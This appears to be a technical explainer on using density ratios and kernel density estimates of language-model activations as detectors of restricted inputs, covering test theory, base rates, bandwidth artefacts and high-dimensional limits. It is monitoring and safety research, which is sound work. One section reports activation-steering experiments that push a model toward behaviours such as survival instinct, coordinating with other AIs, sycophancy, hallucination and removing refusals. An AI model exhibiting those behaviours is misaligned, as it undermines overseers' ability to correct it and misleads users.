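# Density-ratio and kernel density estimates on model activations as risk detectors

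## Activations, densities and the likelihood-ratio test

A density-ratio detector monitors a language model using its activations, the numbers it computes internally, instead of its text. The operator first runs the model on material the operator has restricted, such as instructions for breaking into a computer network, then on permitted versions of the same material, and records the activations both times. A statistical procedure estimates how densely each set of activations fills the space around any given point. For each new input, the detector computes both densities at the point given by the input's activations and divides the restricted density by the permitted one. A high ratio means that activations like these occur more often with restricted material.

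The textbook way to estimate such densities is kernel density estimation, which puts a small bump on every recorded point and averages the bumps. It may not work for vectors with thousands of coordinates, and this is the main difficulty of the subject.

Monitoring a model's internal states is appealing mostly because the model computes them anyway, so a monitor that reuses them adds very little computation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) reports a six-order-of-magnitude reduction in computation compared with monitors that are themselves language models. Google already runs detectors of this general kind on its Gemini models, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the work behind them. Those detectors are probes, small classifiers that learn from labelled internal states. The simplest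 is the linear probe, which scores a state by a weighted sum of its coordinates. The density-ratio approach starts from a 1933 theorem about the best possible test between two hypotheses, and the practical question is how much of the theorem's guarantee remains when the densities have to be estimated.

### What the operator records

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector of d numbers for each token, called an activation. With d = 4,096, a typical size, each activation is a point in 4,096-dimensional space, and a text of 500 tokens produces 500 such points at every layer.

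The operator has to choose a layer. Kramár and colleagues used one from the middle of the model. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B by cross-validation (repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest). Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, used layer 50 of the instruction-tuned version of that model for a different task, and they note that nobody knows the best layer for a concept in advance. The place within the layer also matters. Each layer has an attention component and a feed-forward component (the MLP), and both add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream. Most probing work reads the residual stream, but *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports that, on texts about chemical hazards, probes on the two components'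 own outputs did 7% to 12% better on a log-scaled measure of ranking quality.

The operator usually wants one verdict on the whole input, so the detector must either use a single token position or pool over positions. It can use the last token, the mean over all tokens, the maximum, or a weighted average with weights learned in training. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests, the averaging methods did best and the last token consistently did badly, probably because the stakes of a conversation depend on most of its words. But a few harmful lines in a very long document barely change an average, so Kramár and colleagues built probes that keep only the highest-scoring token.

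For a linear probe, averaging the activations and scoring the average gives the same result as scoring every token and averaging the scores, but this is generally not true for a density ratio. Averaged activations have a different density from single-token activations, and the log ratio at an average point is generally not the average of the log ratios. An operator who estimates the densities from one kind of activation must therefore score new inputs using the same kind.

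### What the labels mean

The restricted sample consists of activations that the operator records on restricted material, and the sanitised sample consists of activations on permitted material, ideally the same texts with the restricted content removed. Pairing the texts matters because a density ratio responds to every difference between the two sets, including irrelevant differences in length, tone or source. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) similarly recommends that tests of fraud defences match each attack with a harmless scenario that has the same urgency, air of authority or request for money.

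These labels record where an activation came from, not whether harm follows. A toxicology lecturer and a poisoner, for example, may well paste in the same paragraph. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) makes this distinction in its subtitle, which calls activation probes "Risk Detectors, Not Context Adjudicators". The labelling process also affects the score. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o label their data, and concede that their probes may simply have learned GPT-4o's interpretation of "high-stakes". Only tests on look-alike inputs can show what a score picks up from its labels in practice.

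### Density, density ratio and risk score

A density is a function that gives how much probability lies near each point, per unit of volume. If a small region around the point x has volume v, an activation lands in it with probability of about the density at x times v. Write p for the density of restricted activations and q for the density of sanitised ones. Then

density ratio: r(x) = p(x) / q(x)

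risk score: s(x) = ln r(x) = ln p(x) − ln q(x)

A score of zero means that the two densities are equal at x. Each additional unit, called a nat, multiplies the ratio by about 2.72. Stretching or shifting the coordinates does not change the true ratio at a given activation, because the unit of volume cancels in the division. It may change an estimate of the ratio.

For example, suppose activations have one coordinate. Sanitised activations follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and restricted activations follow the same distribution shifted to mean 2. The score is then s(x) = 2x − 2. At x = 1, halfway between the means, the score is zero. At x = 3 it is 4 nats, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 55.

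The average risk score over restricted activations has a name of its own, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

KL(p‖q) = average of ln [p(x) / q(x)] over x drawn from p

KL(p‖q) is 2 nats in the example. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two densities are the same. The average score over sanitised activations is −KL(q‖p), here −2 nats. The two divergences are equal in this example but generally differ.

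### The best possible test

Any rule that flags some activations and passes the rest amounts to a choice of region: flag whatever falls inside. Such a rule can make two errors. It can flag a permitted input, and the share of permitted inputs that it flags is its false-positive rate. Or it can pass a restricted one. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, fixed the rate of the first error and asked which region then makes the second error least often. Their answer is the region where the density ratio exceeds a cut-off. In symbols, with P and Q for the probabilities that go with p and q:

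if W = {x : p(x) ≥ k·q(x)} and Q(W) = α, then P(W) ≥ P(A) for every region A with Q(A) = α

Among all tests with the same false-positive rate, a threshold on the true ratio has the highest detection rate. A threshold on the risk score gives the same test, because taking logarithms preserves order.

We can prove this by comparing W with any other region A that has the same false-positive rate. Removing the part they share leaves two remainders with equal probability under q. Since p is at least k times q in W's remainder and less than k times q in A's, W's remainder has at least as much probability under the restricted density p. The shared part adds the same probability to both regions, so W as a whole also has at least as much as A.

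For two normal distributions of equal spread, in any number of dimensions, the edge of W is flat, and a linear probe can find it. Neyman and Pearson also worked through distributions that share a centre but differ in spread, where the best region is the inside or outside of a sphere. There a linear probe ranks inputs no better than chance, while the density ratio still separates them. They also compared the best test with a plausible alternative based on the ordinary sample variance. With five observations, a 1% type I error rate and a true spread twice the hypothesised one, the best test misses 42% of the time and the alternative misses 49%.

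The theorem assumes exact knowledge of both densities, so a badly estimated ratio can still do worse than a plain linear probe. It also concerns only one specified alternative. Neyman and Pearson point out that the best region against one alternative may not be the best against another, so the optimal region may change if next year's restricted inputs differ from this year's sample.

### Prior odds and rare inputs

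The ratio compares two densities and takes no account of how common restricted inputs are. Let π be the share of incoming inputs that are restricted. Of all inputs, a fraction π·p(x)·v is restricted and lands in the small region around x, and a fraction (1 − π)·q(x)·v is permitted and lands there. Dividing the first by the second gives Bayes' theorem in its odds form:

posterior odds = [p(x) / q(x)] × [π / (1 − π)]

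The last factor is the prior odds. The posterior log odds are the risk score plus the log of the prior odds. If one input in 10,000 is restricted, the log prior odds are about −9.2, so the risk score must exceed 9.2 nats for the input to be more likely restricted than permitted. In the bell-curve example, fewer than two restricted inputs in 10,000 score that high.

The same arithmetic applies to alarms. Suppose a detector catches 90% of restricted inputs and flags 1% of permitted ones, and one input in 10,000 is restricted. Out of a million inputs, 100 are restricted and 999,900 are permitted. The detector raises 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so about 0.9% of its alarms are correct. Catching all 100 restricted inputs would raise that share only to about 1%, while cutting the false-positive rate to one in 10,000 and still catching 90 would raise it to about 47%.

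Axelsson (1999) described this problem for computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small installation that logs a million records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be right. He expected that a security officer would soon learn to ignore the alarms if a much smaller share of them were right.

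Applying the formula to a deployed model raises a further problem, because q should be the density of all permitted traffic, and a sanitised sample of chemistry texts represents only permitted chemistry texts. Most of what users send is nothing like them. Pairing the samples keeps irrelevant differences out of the ratio, but it also makes the sanitised sample unrepresentative of everyday use.

### Estimating a density from a sample

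Nobody has p or q, only samples from them. Given n recorded activations x₁, …, xₙ, the kernel density estimate with a Gaussian kernel, in the form that Chen (2017), in *A Tutorial on Kernel Density Estimation and Recent Advances*, sets out, is

p̂(x) = (1/n) · Σᵢ (2πh²)^(−d/2) · exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h²)

Here ‖x − xᵢ‖ is the straight-line distance from x to the i-th recorded point. Each term of the sum is a bell-shaped bump centered on one recorded point, with its width set by the bandwidth h. The estimate is high where many bumps overlap. It has a separate spike at each recorded point if h is too small and loses real features if h is too large. The method works well in one or two dimensions but becomes unreliable as the dimension d grows.

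### Measuring a detector

The most common summary of a detector is the AUROC, the chance that a random restricted example scores above a random sanitised one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A stricter measure is the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate, which is the share of restricted inputs that score above a threshold that, say, only 1% of permitted inputs exceed.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss many of the inputs it should catch at a low false-positive rate. In the bell-curve example, the AUROC is 0.92, yet the test detects only 37% of restricted inputs at a 1% false-positive rate, and no other test can do better on those two curves. Measured detectors show the same gap. McKenzie and colleagues' probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91 across their test sets, and the best of them detected 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-positive rate. In *From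 Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a monitor that combined activations with outwardly observable signals had an AUROC of 0.957 and a detection rate of 64% with false positives capped at 5%.

The gap arises because the AUROC averages the detection rate over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, but an operator can tolerate only very low ones. Most of a detector's AUROC can therefore come from false-positive rates that no operator would accept.

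The problem gets worse when restricted examples are rare, and the AUROC does not reflect this because it compares one restricted example with one sanitised example, however rare restricted examples are. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 that raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of the agents' runs contained an attack. At 0.1%, by the paper's calculation, only 0.4% of its alerts would be correct. Test sets can easily hide this effect. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), between 97% and 99% of flags were correct, but 144 of the 165 runs in the pool were failures. The paper itself points out that no real deployment matches this proportion.

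An operator can set the threshold without any restricted examples by scoring a sample of permitted inputs and cutting at the percentile that matches the chosen false-positive rate. The sample has to be large enough to measure that rate. At a rate of one in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 permitted inputs would produce one false alarm on average, which is far too few to estimate the rate reliably.

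## A risk score from two kernel density estimates, step by step

An operator with a restricted and a sanitised sample can fit one kernel density estimate to each, and the difference of their logarithms is an estimated risk score. No published paper appears to set out the whole procedure for a language model's activations, but each step is standard:

1. Run the model on both sets of texts and record the activations, with the same layer and the same pooling over tokens for both.
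2. Split the texts into three parts: one for fitting the densities, one for choosing the bandwidth and one for setting the threshold. Keep each restricted text in the same part as its sanitised counterpart.
3. Rescale the activations and project them to fewer dimensions, learning the map from the fitting part only.
4. Fit one kernel density estimate, p̂, to the restricted fitting points and another, q̂, to the sanitised ones.
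5. Put a new activation through the same map and score the result x by ŝ(x) = ln p̂(x) − ln q̂(x).
6. Score the sanitised texts in the third part and set the threshold at a high percentile of those scores.

Both samples must go through the same map in step 3. Standardising each sample by its own mean and spread would give them the same mean and remove much of the difference the detector uses to tell them apart.

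The split matters because a kernel density estimate is too high at its own fitting points, where the kernel centred on each point peaks. If an operator set the threshold on the sanitised fitting points, q̂ would be too high there and the risk scores too low. The threshold would then be too low, and new permitted inputs would exceed it more often than intended.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* gives a guarantee for a threshold like the one in step 6. Suppose the operator scores m independent sanitised texts and sets the threshold at the r-th highest score. The false-positive rate on new texts of the same kind then follows a Beta(r, m − r + 1) distribution, or a lower one if scores can tie. With the threshold at the highest score, the operator needs 299 texts to be 95% sure that the false-positive rate is below 1%, and about 30,000 to be equally sure that it is below one in 10,000. The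 guarantee requires independence, so 500 tokens from one text do not count as 500 observations.

The calculation should use logarithms throughout, because a Gaussian bump falls below the smallest number that double precision can hold at about 39 bandwidths from its centre. Beyond that distance from every centre, q̂ becomes exactly zero and the ratio is undefined. The usual remedy is to factor the largest term out of the sum before taking the logarithm.

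### An example in one dimension

Suppose each activation is a single number after projection. The restricted points are 1.0, 1.5 and 2.5, the sanitised points are −1.0, 0.0 and 0.5, and both bandwidths are 0.5.

Suppose a new activation has the value 0.9. Each recorded point contributes exp(−distance² / 2h²), which for this bandwidth is exp(−2 × distance²). The restricted points contribute 0.980, 0.487 and 0.006, or 1.473 in total. The sanitised points contribute 0.001, 0.198 and 0.726, or 0.925 in total. Both samples have the same size and bandwidth, so all other factors cancel, and the score is ln(1.473 / 0.925) = 0.47. The activation is about 1.6 times as likely under the restricted density, which is weak evidence.

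At 6.0, far from every recorded point, the score is 36. Taken literally, this score means that an activation there is more than a thousand trillion times as likely under the restricted density as under the sanitised one. Six data points are too few to justify a ratio that large. If the sanitised bandwidth is 1.0 instead and the restricted one stays at 0.5, the score at 6.0 becomes −8.7, so the same activation now looks safe.

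| How the densities are estimated | Score at 0.9 | Score at 6.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel, both bandwidths 0.5 | 0.47 | 36.0 |
| Kernel, restricted 0.5, sanitised 1.0 | 0.52 | −8.7 |
| Kernel, both bandwidths 1.0 | 0.18 | 9.0 |
| Kernel, both bandwidths 1.5 | 0.10 | 3.9 |
| A normal curve fitted to each sample | 0.47 | 16.5 |

All five methods agree that 0.9 is a borderline case. At 6.0 they disagree even about the sign.

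### Why the far tail reflects the bandwidths

Far from the data, the nearest bump dominates each estimate because a Gaussian falls off so fast. Let D_p be the distance from x to the nearest restricted point and D_q the distance to the nearest sanitised point, and let h_p and h_q be the two bandwidths. For samples of equal size in d dimensions, the score far out is approximately

ŝ(x) ≈ D_q² / 2h_q² − D_p² / 2h_p² + d · ln(h_q / h_p)

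At 6.0, the two distances are 5.5 and 3.5. With both bandwidths at 0.5, the formula gives 60.5 − 24.5 = 36. With only the sanitised bandwidth raised to 1.0, it gives 15.1 − 24.5 + 0.7 = −8.7. The other four data points have almost no influence.

A sample gives very little information about how fast the true density falls beyond its outermost points. The estimate there depends on the kernel's tail, and the bandwidth determines how fast that tail falls. If the two estimates use different bandwidths, the squared-distance terms eventually dominate the score, and any activation far enough away is assigned to the sample with the larger bandwidth, whichever direction it lies in.

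Automatic bandwidth rules can easily produce this situation. In Chen's formula for the best bandwidth, the width is proportional to n^(−1/(d+4)), where n is the sample size and d is the number of dimensions. In one dimension, a tenth as many points gives a bandwidth about 1.6 times as wide, if the two densities have similar shapes. Operators will often have fewer restricted texts than permitted ones, so the restricted density would get the wider bumps and the detector would flag anything strange. In the example, swapping the unequal bandwidths gives an activation at −6.0 a score of about 25, although it lies well beyond the sanitised points and even further from the restricted ones.

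### Repairs

The simplest fix is to use the same bandwidth for both estimates. This removes the last term of the formula, so the sign of the score far from both samples depends on which sample is nearer. But the size of the score is still an artefact of the bandwidth, since doubling the shared bandwidth from 0.5 to 1.0 cuts the score at 6.0 from 36 to 9. With both bandwidths at 0.5, an activation at 2.5, exactly on a restricted point, scores only 8.1, so the remote activation at 6.0 would still rank first in any list of alarms sorted by score.

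A floor deals with this by adding a small constant ε to both densities:

ŝ(x) = ln [(p̂(x) + ε) / (q̂(x) + ε)]

Where both densities are far below ε, the score is close to zero. With ε = 0.001, the score at 6.0 drops from 36 to almost zero, while the score at 0.9 barely changes. But the floor also limits how much real evidence can raise the score. The score at 2.5 falls from 8.1 to 5.6, and no activation can score above about 6.2, which is less than the 9.2 nats needed when one input in 10,000 is restricted. Stretching the coordinates changes both densities but not ε, so the floor's effect depends on the units, and the operator should choose ε relative to the densities of held-out points.

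Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues (2011), in *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison*, change the denominator instead. Their relative density ratio divides the first density by a mixture of the two:

r_α(x) = p(x) / [α·p(x) + (1 − α)·q(x)]

For any α above zero, this ratio cannot exceed 1/α. The ordinary ratio can grow without bound, even when both densities are normal. Yamada and colleagues show that the error of their estimates of the divergence between two distributions depends on the largest value of the true ratio, so a bound helps. For five pairs of densities, they also drew 300 points from each density and estimated the ratio with α at 0, 0.5 and 0.95. The estimates tended to improve as α rose because the target became smoother. But at α = 0.95 the ratio can never exceed about 1.05, so strong and weak evidence give similar values.

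For a detector built from two kernel density estimates, the relative ratio r / (αr + 1 − α) ranks all inputs in the same order as the ordinary ratio r, because it rises whenever r rises. With α = 0.1 and both bandwidths at 0.5, the activation at 0.9 gets 1.5 and the one at 6.0 gets 10, the highest possible value. This upper bound is mainly useful when the operator averages ratios over many tokens, because it keeps a single extreme token from dominating the average.

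Yamada and colleagues fit the relative ratio directly instead of estimating two separate densities. They model it as a weighted sum of Gaussians centred on the points of the first sample. Far from those points, every Gaussian approaches zero, and so does the estimated ratio. With the restricted sample in the numerator, a very unfamiliar input would therefore look permitted. This reverses the direction of the artefact, but the estimate is still unreliable for such inputs.

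The remaining option is to give no score where both densities are low. *Privacy Policy Enforcement Guardrails for Data-Sensitive Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zafar, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that does this for answers a model composes from confidential documents. The detector uses text embeddings (vectors that separate encoder models compute from the finished answer) rather than the answering model's activations. It has one model of typical text for safe answers and another for answers that could identify a person. It compares the difference between their scores with a threshold and sends answers that fit neither model to a human reviewer. The best version abstained on fewer than 11% of inputs.

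The operator can again use held-out texts to decide what counts as a low density. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) describes a similar calibration for prompts that try to bypass a model's safeguards. It measures how far a prompt lies from each known source of such prompts, then computes the share of held-out prompts from that source that lie at least as far away. Similarly, a detector based on densities can abstain if, for each sample, fewer than 1% of the held-out texts have a density as low as the new input's. COBRAS, a detector that uses a kernel density ratio on length-normalised activations, has a calibrated gate for the same purpose.

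Abstention could be impractical in deployment, because most everyday traffic will fit neither paired sample and no operator could review all of it. The operator would have to let those inputs through or add ordinary traffic to the sanitised sample. Adding ordinary traffic is probably safer, but it partly undoes the pairing.

### Subtracting the densities instead

An operator can also avoid the tail problem by subtracting the densities themselves and not their logarithms. Write k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2h²) for the height at x of a bump centred on y. The score is then

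w(x) = average of k(x, y) over restricted points y − average of k(x, y) over sanitised points y

With a shared bandwidth, this equals p̂(x) − q̂(x) times a constant. Up to scale, it is the witness function of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two distributions. The MMD is the largest gap between a function's average under one distribution and its average under the other, over a class of smooth functions that depends on the kernel. The witness function is the function that achieves this gap.

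In the example, w is 0.18 at 0.9 and practically zero at 6.0. An activation far from all the data gets a score near zero, even without a floor or a gate.

The witness function and the log ratio always have the same sign, so they flag the same inputs at a threshold of zero but can disagree at other thresholds. An activation at 3.5 lies one unit beyond the highest restricted point and three units from the nearest sanitised one. Its log ratio is 16, compared with 0.47 for an activation at 0.9. The normal curves from the table also give it a far higher log ratio than the activation at 0.9, at 8.6. But its witness score is only 0.045 because few restricted points lie nearby. A witness threshold of 0.1 would flag the borderline activation at 0.9 but not the much more suspicious one at 3.5.

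The witness function therefore does not preserve the ordering that Neyman and Pearson proved optimal. This matters because a low false-positive rate usually requires a threshold well above zero, where the two scores differ.

The choice of kernel also matters. If k(x, y) is the dot product x·y, the witness function is a linear probe whose weights are the difference between the two sample means. *Steer-to-Detect* (2026), a method for recognising machine-written text from hidden representations, derives the same kind of score from a likelihood ratio. It assumes that each class follows a directional analogue of the normal distribution, with equal concentration in both classes, so the log ratio reduces to a projection onto the difference between the mean directions. If that assumption holds, a kernel estimate would add only noise.

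The MMD can also serve as a score for a whole text. *Probabilistic distances-based hallucination detection in LLMs with RAG* (2025) computes it between the hidden states of the prompt's tokens and those of the response's tokens, and treats a larger distance as a sign that the model has made something up. Because both sets of hidden states come from the same conversation, the method needs no reference density for restricted material, but it does use labelled data to choose which parts of the model to read.

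### Kernelized Activation Steering

*Kernelized Activation Steering* (Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses the witness function for activation steering, which means altering a model's activations while it runs to make some behaviour more or less likely. The usual method records activations with and without the behaviour and adds the difference between the two means to every new activation. This can fail when the activations with the behaviour form two separate clusters, because the difference in means may point to the empty space between them.

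The kernel method moves the current activation a step along the witness function's gradient at that point. Each recorded example of the desired behaviour pulls the activation towards it, each example of the undesired behaviour pushes it away, and nearby examples have more weight. With the product kernel, this reduces to the usual method. Abdullaev and colleagues set the bandwidth to the median pairwise distance between recorded points, which would be 1.5 in the one-dimensional example. They normally take a single step and choose its length using validation data.

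Their clearest test used multiple-choice questions with Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open model from Google. They recorded activations on pairs of texts that shared a question and differed only in the answer, then measured the average probability of the answer that fitted the behaviour on 50 new questions per behaviour. In the main comparison, a system prompt discouraged the behaviour. The probabilities, in per cent, were:

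| Behaviour | No steering | Difference in means | Kernel method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 8.7 | 39.5 | 40.2 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 0.05 | 33.8 | 43.5 |
| Hallucination | 24.0 | 44.0 | 55.0 |
| Preferring immediate reward | 1.3 | 49.6 | 58.5 |
| Survival instinct | 43.7 | 43.6 | 43.8 |
| Sycophancy | 53.2 | 53.5 | 53.7 |

The kernel method beat the difference in means by about 9 to 11 percentage points on three behaviours, and neither method had much effect on the other two. Without the discouraging prompt, the advantage shrank to less than one point on corrigibility and immediate reward, but was still 7.6 points on hallucination. With 50 questions per behaviour, the smaller gaps may well be noise.

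In a test of removing refusals, the kernel method beat the linear one on two of three models and matched it on the third. It also induced a visual style in an image generator more strongly than an existing method did at most settings. Steered runs took about 1.5% longer than unsteered ones.

Abdullaev and colleagues also tried an approximation that evaluates the kernel at only 64 reference points. It raised corrigibility from 43.5% to 51.8% and lowered preference for immediate reward from 58.5% to 55.3%. A detail of the kernel computation can therefore matter about as much as choosing a kernel over a simple difference in means.

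These results are only indirect evidence for a detector. The method rescales each step to a fixed length, so it uses only the direction of the witness function's gradient. A detector needs the function's value, and the experiments did not test whether that value separates restricted from permitted inputs.

### Kernel densities on real model states

An informal experiment classified sentences using kernel densities of activations from three Pythia models and three versions of GPT-2, all small and old by current standards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the sentences on ten subjects with twelve attributes, such as "in Japanese" or "in all upper case". For each layer and each combination of subject and attribute, the experimenter fitted a one-dimensional density to the individual numbers in the activations, ignoring which coordinate each number came from. The experimenter then assigned each new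 sentence to the combination that gave its numbers the highest total log density, with a small floor on each density.

The densities identified Japanese very well, and Spanish and capital letters moderately well. They did worse on subjects, many of which had F1 scores (which combine missed cases and false alarms, with a maximum of 1) between 0.2 and 0.35. Guessing among ten equally common subjects would give about 0.1. The subject scores are not very encouraging, because restricted and sanitised texts on the same topic would probably differ more subtly than economics and American football do. But the method ignored the coordinates, and so discarded most of the information in each activation.

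Using only extreme values raised the average F1 by 0.03 for subjects and 0.06 for attributes in four of the models, but failed almost completely in the two smallest Pythia models. Many combinations were also misclassified as one of the same few. Densities with unusually wide tails could cause this, as the wider bandwidth did in the example. However, the pattern weakened when only extreme values were used, which is evidence against that explanation.

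Ricco, Cima and Di Pietro (2025) came closer to the two-density score in *Hallucination Detection*, but they used embeddings of keywords from the answers instead of activations. They asked Llama 2 and Llama 3 the same 64 questions about events after Llama 2's training data ended, and labelled Llama 2's answers as hallucinated and Llama 3's as correct. They fitted one kernel density to the distances between hallucinated answers and another to the distances between correct ones. To classify a new answer, they measured its distances to the recorded answers in each class, summed the log densities of those distances under that class's estimate, and chose the class with the higher total.

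The best reported configuration was right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This may overstate how well the method detects hallucinations, because every hallucinated answer came from one model and every correct answer from the other. The densities may therefore partly reflect differences in how the two models write.

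## Kernel density estimates in thousands of dimensions

In one dimension, a kernel risk score is unreliable mainly beyond the edge of the data. In thousands of dimensions, it is also unreliable for ordinary inputs, because nearly every new activation lies far from every recorded one. Classical theory gives the number of points needed for a good estimate. A more recent analysis draws on statistical physics to describe what the estimate becomes when there are too few.

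### How many points the estimate needs

One of the two kinds of error in a kernel density estimate is bias. The estimate blurs the density because each bump moves probability from peaks into valleys. The bumps are symmetric, so the effect of a steady slope cancels out and only curvature matters. In Chen's derivation, the bias is proportional to h² times the curvature of the density at x, where h is the bandwidth.

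The other error comes from chance. Roughly n·h^d·p(x) recorded points lie within a bandwidth of x, and when that number is small, the estimate depends heavily on which points the operator happened to record. The variance is proportional to p(x)/(n·h^d). Adding the squared bias gives

squared error ≈ A·h⁴ + B/(n·h^d)

where A and B depend on the density and the kernel. A narrow bandwidth reduces the first term and increases the second. The sum is smallest at the best bandwidth given earlier, proportional to n^(−1/(d+4)), and substituting it gives

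best squared error ∝ n^(−4/(d+4))

Chen's tutorial mistakenly prints the exponent as −2/(d+4); its own error formula leads to −4/(d+4). *Minimax density estimation for growing dimension* (McDonald, 2017) gives the same corrected value.

With 100 points in one dimension, the error is proportional to 100^(−4/5). Ignoring constants, matching it in d dimensions takes 100^((d+4)/5) points:

| Dimensions | Points needed |
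|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 5 | 4,000 |
| 10 | 400,000 |
| 20 | 4 × 10⁹ |
| 50 | 4 × 10²¹ |
| 4,096 | 10¹⁶⁴⁰ |

The constants also change with d, so only the orders of magnitude are meaningful. By the same rule, recording 10,000 activations instead of one at d = 4,096 reduces the squared error by less than 1%.

### A lower bound for every method

A better estimator than the kernel one would not remove this difficulty. McDonald considers all densities with a given degree of smoothness β, where β = 2 corresponds to the case above. He shows that for any method whatsoever, some density in the class makes the expected error at least a constant times

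(d^d / n^β)^(1/(2β+d))

A kernel estimate with a well-chosen bandwidth achieves this rate, so no other method can beat it by more than a constant factor in the worst case. For β = 2, the squared bound is the usual n^(−4/(d+4)) times d^(2d/(d+4)). The extra factor approaches d² as d grows, but it is part of the constant in analyses where d is fixed.

The proof starts from a Gaussian density and divides part of the space into a grid of small cells, each of which may or may not contain a slight ripple in the density. The number of cells grows exponentially with d, and each holds too few data points to tell whether its ripple is there, so any method must get many cells wrong.

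For the error to shrink to zero as the sample grows, d must grow at least slightly more slowly than log n. The natural log of 10,000 is 9.2, and log n reaches 4,096 only when n is about 10¹⁷⁷⁹. The lower bound applies only above a minimum sample size that grows very fast with d, though McDonald attributes that minimum to his proof technique.

The bound describes the hardest density in the class, and the density of activations may be easier to estimate. It also applies to densities rather than their ratio, which can be simple even when both densities are full of ripples, if the ripples are the same in both. Estimating two densities and dividing them may therefore be harder than the detector requires, although direct estimates of the ratio can also fail.

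### Why distances stop varying

A kernel estimate uses only the distances from the new activation to the recorded ones, and in high dimensions these distances become very similar. Suppose that activations follow a standard Gaussian distribution, with independent coordinates of mean 0 and variance 1. The difference between two points then has variance 2 in each coordinate. Summed over d coordinates, the squared distance has mean 2d and standard deviation 2√(2d), so its relative variation is

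2√(2d) / 2d = √(2/d)

If activations have independent standard normal coordinates, the standard deviation of the squared distance between two of them is 141% of its mean in one dimension and 2.2% at d = 4,096. At d = 4,096, the squared distance is typically 8,192 give or take 181, and the distance is about 90.5 give or take 1. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) cites older work on the same effect, in which a point's nearest neighbour becomes almost as distant as its farthest.

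With a moderate bandwidth, small relative differences in distance make the bumps contribute very unequally to the estimate, because the kernel exponentiates the squared distance. With h = 1, a change of one standard deviation in squared distance changes the exponent by about 90 nats, which changes a bump's contribution by a factor of about 10³⁹.

### Biroli and Mézard's three regimes

Biroli and Mézard (2024), in *Kernel Density Estimators in Large Dimensions*, work out what happens to the estimate under these conditions. The classical theory holds d fixed while n grows. They let both grow together and hold fixed the ratio

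α = (ln n) / d

The logarithm appears because the height of a distant bump shrinks exponentially with d, so only an exponentially large sample can compensate.

Their argument compares the estimate at a fixed point x, averaged over many possible samples, with the estimate that an operator would typically get from one sample. With narrow bumps, most of the average comes from recorded points that lie unusually close to x. The expected number of such points in a sample is e^(d(α − J)), where J measures how improbable that distance is. If J is greater than α, the expected number is far below one and a typical sample contains no such point. Most of the average then comes from rare samples that the operator will almost certainly never draw.

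This gives two threshold bandwidths, h_CLT and the smaller h_G:

- **Above h_CLT**, many points contribute and the central limit theorem holds. The estimate varies around its average according to a normal distribution, as the classical theory assumes.
- **Between h_G and h_CLT**, the estimate still settles near its average, but its fluctuations have heavy tails and rare samples dominate the variance.
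- **Below h_G**, the typical estimate is far smaller than the average, and a few recorded points make up nearly all of it. To leading order, it equals the height of the nearest point's bump divided by n.

Physicists call the change at h_G a glass transition. The sum of bumps has the same mathematical form as the random energy model, a standard model of disordered materials. In that model, a few lowest-energy states dominate at low temperature.

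Biroli and Mézard illustrate the theory with 164 standard Gaussian points in 51 dimensions, for which α = 0.1. The predicted thresholds for the bandwidth h are about 1.61 and 1.37. They fixed one point x, generated 100,000 samples, and computed the estimate at x from each. With h = 3, the estimates clustered around their average. With h = 0.9, which is close to the bandwidth that minimises the mean squared error, the typical estimate was well below the average. The chance of an estimate more than z times the typical value fell only as z^(−m), with a predicted m of about 0.44, so a tenfold increase in z cuts the probability by a factor of less than three.

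The paper contradicts itself on how the thresholds change with α. The overview and a lemma say that they rise, while another passage says that they fall. The formulas support the second version. For standard Gaussian data and a Gaussian kernel, the lower threshold satisfies

α = ½ · [ln(1 + 1/h_G²) − (1/h_G²) / (1 + 1/h_G²)²]

The right-hand side shrinks as h_G grows, so a larger α means a smaller h_G. This makes sense because more data should permit narrower bumps. For large α, the threshold is approximately e^(−α).

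### The best-fitting bandwidth is in the lowest regime

In the cases Biroli and Mézard analyse, including Gaussian data with any well-behaved covariance, the best bandwidth lies below h_G, in the lowest regime. They define the best bandwidth as the one that minimises the KL divergence from the true density to the estimate, rather than the mean squared error, which rare samples dominate. An operator who maximises the average log density of held-out activations, a common way to choose the bandwidth, is aiming for this same value.

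The paper tested the prediction with 10,000 points in 1,000 dimensions, scoring 200 new points with three kernel shapes. The measured KL divergence agreed closely with the theory. The paper gives α as 0.004 for this test, apparently using a base-10 logarithm. With the natural logarithm, α is 0.009, still far smaller than in the first example.

For a Gaussian kernel, the best bandwidth is simply the distance to the nearest recorded point divided by √d. Applying their formulas to 10,000 standard Gaussian points gives the following values:

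| Dimensions | α | h_G | Best bandwidth | KL divergence at the best bandwidth (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.002 | 4.2 | 1.36 | 1,260 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 2.9 | 1.30 | 270 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 1.4 | 1.05 | 14 |
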